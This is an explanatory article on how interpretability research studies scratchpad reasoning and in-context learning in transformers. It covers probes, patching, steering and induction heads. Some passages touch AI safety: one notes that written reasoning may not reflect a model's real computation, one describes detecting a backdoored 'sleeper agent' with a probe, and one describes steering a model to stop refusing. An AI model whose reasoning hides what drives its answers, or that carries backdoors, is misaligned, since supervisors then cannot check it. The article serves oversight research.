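# Internal mechanisms behind scratchpad reasoning and in-context learning in large language models

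## Two abilities and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use, the weights then stay the same. Even so, the model can solve harder problems when it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and it can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user supplies. Engineers did not program either ability, so researchers have to study the trained network to learn how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, as the study of how a network computes its behaviour, in contrast to tests that look only at inputs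 and outputs.

### A sum with written steps

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad, which is text that a model writes for its own use before its answer. One of the paper's training examples adds 29 and 57. Without a scratchpad, the model has to output 86 at once. With one, it first copies out the two numbers and a carry of 0. On the next line, it adds 9 and 7 and writes a 6 and a carry of 1. On the line after that, it adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and then it writes the answer, 86.

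The team fine-tuned a range of models (trained already trained models further on a narrower task) on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned addition with the scratchpad, but without it even the largest, with one billion weights, failed. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training set, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were.

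Written steps did not always help. The team trained a much larger model to predict the output of human-written Python programs, using only 374 programming problems. Direct prediction was right 10% of the time, while line-by-line tracing was right 5% of the time. Tracing improved once the team added programs the model had generated to the training data.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the benefit of written steps without further training. They put worked problems in the prompt, usually eight, each with its reasoning written out, and the model followed the format. In their opening illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only answers, but after seeing examples with reasoning, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered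 9. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights; smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

That threshold applies to the models of 2022. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites a 2025 analysis of 20 benchmarks that found large gains from the method mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or negative ones elsewhere.

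Some authors distinguish "scratchpad" from "chain of thought". *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, and treats a chain of thought as a plain sequence of intermediate values. The difference matters little for the mechanism, because in both cases the model writes text that its later computation can use. "Scratchpad", "chain of thought" and "written reasoning" can therefore mean the same thing here.

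### A word task from three demonstrations

In-context learning means doing a task better because of material in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made it widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One of their tasks is to recover a word after someone has put a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. A prompt with three demonstrations (worked input-output examples) could look like this:

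```
r/i!v.e r = river
g!a.r/d e!n = garden
w.i/n!t e.r = winter
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

The last line is an item from the GPT-3 paper, and the correct continuation is "succession". The prompt does not include the rule. GPT-3 solved about 8% of such items from an instruction alone, 45% after one demonstration and 67% after a hundred. It solved less than 1% of items on another task, restoring words spelled backwards, however many demonstrations it had.

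Brown and colleagues took the rise as a sign that the model learns such tasks at the time of use, because it can hardly do them without demonstrations and strings this artificial are unlikely to occur in the training data, though they could not rule that out. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model trained on web text may well have learned to read garbled words already, in which case the demonstrations only indicate which of its skills to apply. Brown and colleagues allowed for this by defining their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task or recognises patterns it met in training. Much of the later dispute over in-context learning is about which of these happens.

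The two abilities also overlap. The worked problems in Wei and colleagues' prompts were demonstrations, and the model learned from them to write out steps.

### Inside one forward pass

GPT-3 and nearly all its successors are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words; GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 numbers each, and it has 96 layers. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run of this process is called a forward pass.

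Each layer adds to the vector at a position and leaves the rest of it standing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information through it. If x stands for the vectors at all positions, a layer performs two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

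x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

What an early layer adds to the residual stream stays available to every later layer unless another layer removes it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can study what each component added.

The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel, 96 to a layer in GPT-3. Heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three short vectors, 128 numbers long in GPT-3:

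- The query encodes what kind of material would be of use at the current position.
- The key encodes what kind of material a position has to offer.
- The value holds the content that the head will pass on.

The head scores each available position by multiplying the current query with that position's key, number by number, and adding up the products. The score is high when the query and key point in the same direction. The head divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, then uses the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that sum to one. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In models that write from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

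Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where information comes from, values determine what information is moved, and these two roles are separable. In the sum above, a head might match the position of the tens digit to the position of the written carry and copy the 1 across. Another head could copy in the same way but match positions by a different rule.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. It multiplies the vector into a wider space, four times as wide in GPT-3, applies a nonlinear function such as setting all negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result back to the original width. The nonlinear step lets the MLP respond to combinations. For example, if the stream at some position holds both a 9 and a 7 to be added, an MLP could write "6, carry 1". Barez and colleagues also credit MLPs with much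 of a model's recall of facts. Researchers have found MLPs harder to analyse than heads, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, and called the omission a major weakness.

### Depth, and what a written token changes

Within a forward pass, a layer can use only what lower layers have already computed, so a step that needs another step's result has to happen higher in the stack. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another in sequence, to within a small constant factor. A longer prompt adds positions that are processed in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Pan and colleagues call depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning that a model does not write down, and formal results support this claim for problems where the number of serial steps grows with the length of the input.

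To produce the next token, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Attention gives the new pass access to earlier positions, but a head in layer 10 receives only what the layers below it computed there. It cannot use a result that first appeared in layer 90 unless that result was written as a token. A written token enters the first layer as the input at a new position, so all 96 layers can build on it. Ten written tokens allow a chain of dependent steps up to about ten times as long as a single pass does.

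Only the identity of one token from the vocabulary passes from the top of the stack to the bottom. Nye and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a definite "6" does not pick up the small errors that build up in a vector over a long calculation.

GPT-3's arithmetic partly fits this account. When it answered directly after a set of demonstrations, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues noticed that it often failed to carry a 1. But limited depth cannot be the whole reason, since 96 layers are far more than five digits should require, and a network can work out much of the carrying in parallel. How well the model learned the procedure in training must also matter, and Nye and colleagues attribute such errors only partly to the single forward pass.

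Extra passes also don't help by themselves. In one variant of their experiment, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed. It scored about the same as it did with no steps. The gain also disappeared when the model gave its reasoning after the answer. For those models, the gain depended on both what the tokens contained and whether they came before the answer.

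### Three strengths of claim

Research on these mechanisms often uses similar words for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that a component matters to an ability, meaning that removing or altering it makes the model perform worse. A component can matter in this sense without carrying out the relevant computation, much as a calculator needs a power supply that does no arithmetic.

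A stronger claim is that a circuit carries out a stated algorithm. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components or representations and the edges are the flow of information between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make both the weaker and the stronger kind of claim about three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a line that winds round as the number grows, and that this helix has a strong causal role in addition and subtraction. They make the stronger claim when they propose that the models add *a* and *b* by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the two helices much as one adds turns of a clock hand. Because this proposal describes how the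 models compute the sum, it predicts which intermediate quantities should exist inside them and which errors should follow from disturbing those quantities. The proposal could be wrong even if the helix matters as much as they found.

The strongest claim is that the circuit is a module, meaning a separable part of the network that does one job and that the model reuses across tasks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an "addition module" that also stores numbers as positions on circles. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum separately modulo 2, 5 and 10, which gives 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 4 as well as 14, so something else has to determine the tens digit. Even if all this arithmetic is correct, the circuit is a module only if the same components also do the adding when the model works out a date or totals a bill, and if damaging them leaves the model's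 other abilities mostly intact.

These claims are also harder to weigh because a behaviour can have several mechanisms at once. According to *Language model mysteries revealed*, a brief news item on Anthropic's research, the company's model Claude does mental arithmetic along parallel paths. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute, leaving it unclear whether that pathway would suffice alone. Evidence for one mechanism is therefore seldom evidence against another, and two research groups can each be right about the part they examined.

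There are four main candidate mechanisms for in-context learning. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote what followed it. The model may also recognise a task it already knows, perhaps through a function vector, which can induce the task in a prompt that has no demonstrations. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. The fourth candidate is mesa-optimisation, where the trained model itself runs an optimisation procedure while in use. For written reasoning, the text may serve as external memory and supply extra serial computation. The model may also hold intermediate results in its activations (the numbers it computes during a pass) and never write them. Or it may settle on the answer early and produce the steps as a justification.

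### Why the mechanism matters for safety

People who supervise an AI system need to know whether its text reveals how it reached its answer. If the model computes its answer through the written steps, a person or a second program can read them and catch a harmful plan or a bad inference before the model acts on it. But if that computation happens in the activations, the text can look sound without showing what determined the answer, and supervisors need ways to inspect the network. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its interpretability research, because seeing a model's mechanisms would let people check whether the model is aligned with human values.

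Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model, but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also read 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer and found the reasoning valid in all but two. This check shows that the written steps are sound, but not whether the model needed them, because a model that already had its answer before writing the first line could produce equally sound steps.

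## How a hidden mechanism can be detected

Different computations can produce the same text, and researchers have several ways to tell them apart. Some methods show that the model contains a particular piece of information, others that take more work show that this information affects the output, and a few help determine how the model uses it.

### Tests that use only outputs

The simplest method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A researcher writes down two algorithms that could explain a behaviour, looks for inputs on which they give different answers, and checks which answers the model gives. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape. A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant can reveal this, because a model that goes by shape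 should call it a cat. Ordinary photographs of elephants can't, because hide and shape both lead to the same answer.

Held-out examples can show whether a network has memorised answers or calculates them. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, researchers trained small networks on part of the table for modular addition (addition in which the total wraps round, as on a clock face). The networks soon gave correct answers to the sums they had seen, but they stayed near chance on unseen sums for a long time before improving sharply. Memorised answers would not help with unseen sums, so by then the networks had some general method.

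The outputs of a network that adds correctly do not reveal its method, because every correct method gives the same sums. Researchers who analyzed the internal computations of one such network found that it used trigonometric identities, whereas a person would probably have added and carried.

### Reading information out of activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the carry in a sum, a researcher runs it on a few thousand sums, saves the residual stream at one layer and position each time, and labels each saved vector "carry" or "no carry". A linear probe then learns one weight for every number in the vector:

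score = w · h + b

Here h is the saved vector, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive score means the probe predicts a carry. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on new sums.

High probe accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information at that location, but the model may never use it. An early layer may have written it to the residual stream without any later component reading it. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with a carry, such as large digits.

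More powerful probes can do the computation themselves. A probe with several layers could work out the carry wherever the stream still holds both digits. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can make even a network with random weights appear to implement a chosen algorithm. The usual safeguard is a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. If it scored, say, 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success would reflect its own capacity.

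Amnesic probing goes a step further and removes what the probe found. It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · w / w · w) w

The rest of the forward pass then runs on h′. If the model now gets sums with a carry wrong but still gets the others right, it was probably using that information. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy elsewhere. The subtraction can also leave traces of the information or remove part of another concept.

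A probe alone is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe work on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. Researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's activations on the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given one triggered and one normal prompt, the direction defined by this difference scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Such a probe would make a good alarm, but it doesn't show how the trigger produces the behaviour.

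The logit lens needs no training. It takes the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token, and applies it to vectors from lower layers to show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads A B C A B and should continue with C. The token C might enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

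Lower layers may not store information in the format that the last layer uses, so a readout at layer 6 can be garbled even if the model has already computed something. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show that output and skip the intermediate results. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation influences later output. Even a legible token may play no part in the answer, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

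### Removing a component

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an average, to see how the model's performance changes. A researcher measures how well the model does a task, overwrites the output of one attention head on every prompt, and measures again. Overwriting with the head's average output disturbs the model less than overwriting with zeros, because zero has no special meaning to later layers and the head may never output it in normal use.

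If performance falls after an ablation, the model needed something in the ablated output, but perhaps nothing specific to the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt encode that the text is English, that the sentence is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that destroys any of this information can stop the model from answering "Rome". Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single head can also do several unrelated jobs. Researchers therefore have to test the ablated model on other tasks too, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of heads at random.

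Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablated a name mover, other heads that had not been copying the name started copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that adds 1 to the right answer's score lowers the score by only about 0.3.

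Some attention heads make the right answer less likely, so removing them improves performance. A proposed circuit that leaves them out can seem to do the task better than the whole model.

### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching changes one fact and keeps the rest of the situation the same. It copies an internal activation from one run into another to see whether it carries the effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

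1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. One such patch reveals little. In practice, according to *PatchLens* (2026), researchers repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

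A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Raising *e* to this difference gives the odds of "Paris" against "Rome". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Logit difference | Odds, Paris to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 55 to 1 |
| Corrupted | −2 | 1 to 7 |
| Corrupted, with one head patched | 2.5 | 12 to 1 |

The patch moved the logit difference by 4.5, out of the 6 that separate the corrupted run from the clean one:

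(2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

The head restored 75% of the effect, but this doesn't measure its share of the computation, because it may only be passing on what other components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer completely, because its clean value already reflects what the head copied. Similarly, the head in the example might only move a location that MLPs had looked up.

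The percentages for different components also don't have to add up to 100. If either of two heads can supply the location on its own, patching either one might restore 75%. If the model needs both, patching only one might restore nothing, because the other still has its corrupted value.

Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, helps to tell these cases apart. Corrupting one head breaks the answer if the model needs both, but changes little if either will do. For example, corrupting the head that restored 75% might lower the logit difference only from 4 to 3.4, or 10% of the range. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

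The 75% figure also depends on the measure. The same patch restored the answer completely if the measure is which of the two cities ranks higher. It restored 93% if the measure is the probability of "Paris", assuming the model puts all its probability on these two cities. That probability rose from 12% to 92%, compared with 98% in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because the contributions of components to it roughly add up. But the logit difference can rise merely because the logit for "Rome" has fallen, which is likely when a patch damages the model generally. They therefore advise looking at each logit separately.

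Patching also cannot detect anything that the two prompts have in common. Both prompts here ask for a place, so the components that register this do not show up, even if the model could not answer without them. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key words for similar ones with adding random noise to their vectors. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the peak effect of patching groups of MLPs was two to five times as high with noise. On the John and Mary task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads, and each found only one of the three name movers when logit difference was the measure. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because noise can put the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

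Path patching refines activation patching by changing only what one component receives from another, which shows whether a head affects the output directly or through a later head. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on the weights instead, on the grounds that activation patching shows where information takes effect but not which weights the ability comes from.

A circuit found by patching may hold only for one prompt format. If every test sentence begins "John and Mary" and John is always the giver, the answer is always the second name. A head that attends to the second name would then look the same as one that finds the name mentioned only once. Starting some sentences with "Mary and John", while keeping John as the giver, distinguishes the two heads. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore limit any patching result to the kind of prompts it came from. According to Barez and colleagues, even on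 the prompts it was built for, a circuit usually accounts for only 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

### Patching written reasoning

In the Eiffel Tower example, a patch's effect is measured on the scores for the next token. A written solution of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes, and a patch in one pass can affect any of the later ones. A patch in the 20th pass may leave the 21st token unchanged but alter the 90th. Or it may replace "so" with "therefore", which changes the wording of every later sentence but not the answer. It isn't obvious which of these changes to measure.

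Once the texts differ, positions in the two runs also no longer correspond. The position that holds a carried 1 in one solution may hold a comma in the other, so the researcher has no matching activation to copy. A patch can also affect the answer in two ways. Later attention heads use the altered activations, and the model takes the altered text as input. Forcing the model to keep the original text blocks the second route, but the model is then continuing words it might not have written.

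The number of possible patches also grows. A model of GPT-3's size has 9,216 attention heads, so a 300-token solution allows about 2.8 million patches of one head at one position. Many would have no visible effect, because written reasoning often repeats a result and the model can use either copy.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* makes the search smaller by patching groups of positions.

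The groups in this 2026 paper are the tokens of the question, "filler" tokens (such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation), and the two together. Filler is a reasonable choice because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku stored important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. Patching a whole group is more likely to catch an effect spread across several tokens, but it cannot show which token carried it.

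### Adding a vector

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and leaves the weights and the prompt as they are. To build one for refusal, a researcher averages the activations on prompts that the model refuses, does the same for similar prompts that it answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. With v for the result and α for a chosen strength, the model then runs on

h′ = h + αv

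If adding the direction v makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer requests it would have refused, then v can control refusal. The same test works on a probe, whose weights can serve as v. Function vectors also rely on this kind of addition.

Steering a behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large α can push the stream far outside its normal range, change several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one set of prompts may not work on another. Comparing the result with that of a random vector of the same length is useful, since any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

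### Following components through training

If developers save copies of a model during training, researchers can check whether a component and an ability appear together. In the modular addition experiments, researchers worked out the finished trigonometric circuit and then measured how much of it existed in each earlier copy. The circuit had grown gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still near chance. Accuracy rose sharply when the circuit was complete and the network lost what it had memorised.

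A component and an ability that appear at the same time are only correlated, since the same stage of training may produce both. Some sudden improvements also result from how answers are scored. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If errors on different digits are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, and most of that rise comes near the end.

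Changing the training provides better evidence. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment on models that learn to fill in missing words. Attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. Training can also move a function from one component to another while the algorithm stays the same, so a finding about a particular attention head may hold for only one stage of training.

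### Drawing the steps as a graph

Attribution graphs attempt to show the chain of steps behind one output. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to Lindsey and colleagues' study, introduced the method.

*Circuit Tracing* replaces the model's MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder", a network that imitates them using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often match a recognisable concept. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers keep the original attention patterns, add error terms wherever the imitation is inaccurate, and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then discard the weak links and group features with similar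 meanings by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut in parallel with this two-step route.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because the intervention produced a specific new answer rather than just a wrong one.

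The method has large gaps. Error terms have no interpretation, and the replacement model may reach the same output as the original by different steps. The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why a head attended to one position rather than another, a serious omission for in-context learning. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Researchers elsewhere can now look for failures because Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws such graphs for models with public weights.

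### What a proposed mechanism should predict

If a proposed mechanism is right, it should predict behaviour that nobody used in proposing it. For example, if the head imagined earlier copies the written carry in 29 + 57 to the tens column, then changing that carry to 0 before the model continues should make the model write 7 instead of 8 in the tens column and answer 76. If it still writes 8, it got the carry from somewhere else. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

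An intervention on the head should have an equally specific effect. Replacing its output with the output from a run with a carry of 0 should lower the tens digit by exactly one and leave the 6 unchanged. If the tens digit becomes random instead, the head matters to addition, but the experiment has not shown that the head copies the carry.

Some interventions should not have this effect. Patching in the head's output from a different sum that also has a carry of 1, or patching randomly chosen heads, should change nothing. Removing the head should not affect sums that have no carry. The researcher should write these predictions down before running the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, fixed the labels and groupings of their features before measuring the effects of their interventions.

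The mechanism should also hold in other models and formats. Another model won't have the same head in the same place, so the researcher looks for a component that does the same job and responds to the same interventions. Within one model, the researcher can change the layout of the scratchpad or write the numbers as words. If the head copies the carry only when the digits are in columns, it may still be a real mechanism, but the claim then covers only addition in columns.

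## In-context learning as matching and copying

The simplest account of in-context learning is that the model finds an earlier point in the prompt that resembles the current one and repeats what came next. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found attention heads that do this in very small transformers and named them induction heads. In small models, researchers can read the mechanism directly from the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such heads might carry out most of the in-context learning in large models too.

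### Two heads in sequence

Suppose the prompt so far is A B C A, where each letter stands for any token. An induction circuit predicts B, and it needs two attention heads in different layers to do so.

The previous-token head sits in the earlier layer. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

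| Position | Own token | Preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 4, it forms its query from the token there, A, and its keys from the "preceding token" entries. The query matches the key at position 2, so most of the attention goes there. The value at position 2 carries the token at that position, B, so the head's output raises the logit of B.

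A single ordinary layer cannot do this, because before the first layer the vector for B contains no information about the A that precedes it. Another head must first add that information.

The circuit works for any A and B, so it can continue a name that never occurred in training. It can also repeat whole passages, because once the model has written B, the same matching process leads to position 3 and promotes C.

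Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this description on a two-layer model in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention pattern with perfect attention to the previous position recovered 99% of the performance that the model loses without that head. Replacing the induction head's pattern with attention to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered about another 10%.

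Some models reach the same result differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position number, and a later head attends to the position after it.

### Two scores

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, because different circuits can do the same job and circuits in large models are hard to trace. They measure this behaviour on random tokens, where nothing the model learned about language helps it predict the next one. A head counts as an induction head if it scores well on two properties.

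The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a clear formula for it. The researcher takes N random tokens, repeats them once in the same order, and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

score = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5, and the first term of the sum is the attention from position 6 (the second A) to position 2 (the first B). A head that always puts all its attention on the right position scores 1.

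The copying score measures how much the head's output favors the token it attends to. The researcher converts the output into logits, keeps the ones the head raises above the average, and calculates the attended token's share of the total increase. Olsson and colleagues rescale this share so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token's logit and −1 means it raises only those of other tokens. This second score is necessary because some heads in their larger models attended to the right token but lowered its logit.

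Such heads appear in many model families. Tom Lieberum found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo soon after the definition appeared, and Saldaña Ulloa (2026, *Reading Without a Reader*) reproduced the finding in the Pythia models.

### From copying to counting

If A has occurred several times with different continuations, the induction head finds several matches. In the sequence A B A C A B A, B followed the earlier A's twice and C followed once. All three matches have the same score, so each gets a third of the attention, and the head copies a mixture of two-thirds B and one-third C. In effect, the circuit counts the continuations and predicts B with probability 2/3. In a full language model, other components also add to the logits, so the final probability can differ.

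This is how an n-gram model works, a much older kind of language model that predicts the next word from counts of what followed the last few words. Pure counting assigns zero probability to any continuation that has not yet occurred, and long contexts rarely occur twice. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that an induction circuit can avoid both problems.

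In their analysis, previous-token heads write the last k tokens onto each position, and the induction head gives every earlier position a weight that depends on how many of those k tokens match the current context. In the simplest version, where every matching token counts equally:

weight of a position = e^(β × number of matching tokens)

β controls how sharply the head distinguishes good matches from poor ones. In the sequence above, with k = 1 and e^β = 10, the three positions that follow an A each have weight 10. The other three positions that could be copied, all of which hold an A, each have weight 1. The total is 33, so the circuit predicts B with probability 20/33 (61%), C with 10/33 (30%) and A with 3/33 (9%). As β grows, the prediction approaches the strict count of 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

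With k = 2, a position has weight 100 if it matches both tokens, 10 if it matches one and 1 if it matches neither. Full matches dominate if there are enough of them. If the two-token context has not appeared before, positions that match one token determine the prediction. Designers of n-gram models had to write a rule for falling back on shorter contexts, but here the fallback follows from the softmax.

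A token that marks the beginning of the text can serve a similar purpose. If the head always gives it some attention, and its value is an even mixture of the whole vocabulary, every token gets at least a small probability of coming next. In a vocabulary of five tokens, adding one imaginary occurrence of each changes the predicted probability of B from 2/3 to (2 + 1)/(3 + 5), or 3/8. C gets 2/8, and each of the three tokens that never followed A gets 1/8.

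D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a five-token vocabulary in which each token depended on the previous two. The trained models, including an ordinary transformer with MLPs, developed the predicted attention patterns. In a version of the task where contexts ending in the same token tended to have similar continuations, a hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers predicted as well as the fully trained models. The models were trained only on this task, so the result shows what an induction circuit can compute and that training can find one, but not how much a language model relies on it.

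Some evidence from a real language model supports this. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on passages from novels. A token that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the attention that heads usually gave at that distance. This rose to 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more. Oskin takes this to be the rule D'Angelo and colleagues describe, but the fit to an exponential rule is loose because attention increases much less from two tokens to three or more than from one to two.

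### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text from its average loss on the 500th, which didn't require choosing any tasks. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so lower is better. If the model uses the earlier text, the later token should be easier to predict.

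They followed 34 models through training, ranging from one layer to forty layers with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, the advantage of the later token started below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one. The change happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there.

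The models' errors changed as well. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the abrupt change, a model predicted later parts of the repeated name "Dursleys" much better, but it gave "Potter" a lower probability than before because it now predicted "Dursley" again. A model that had simply become better at English would be unlikely to make this mistake more often.

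Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence and rated the strength of each. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads do *most* of in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together in training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
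| Ablating the heads removes the ability | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |
| The same heads also do abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility |
| The circuit explains how they would do it | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike | – | – | analogy |

The change of architecture was a neat test. The team let each head mix the key at a position with the key of the position before it:

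new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

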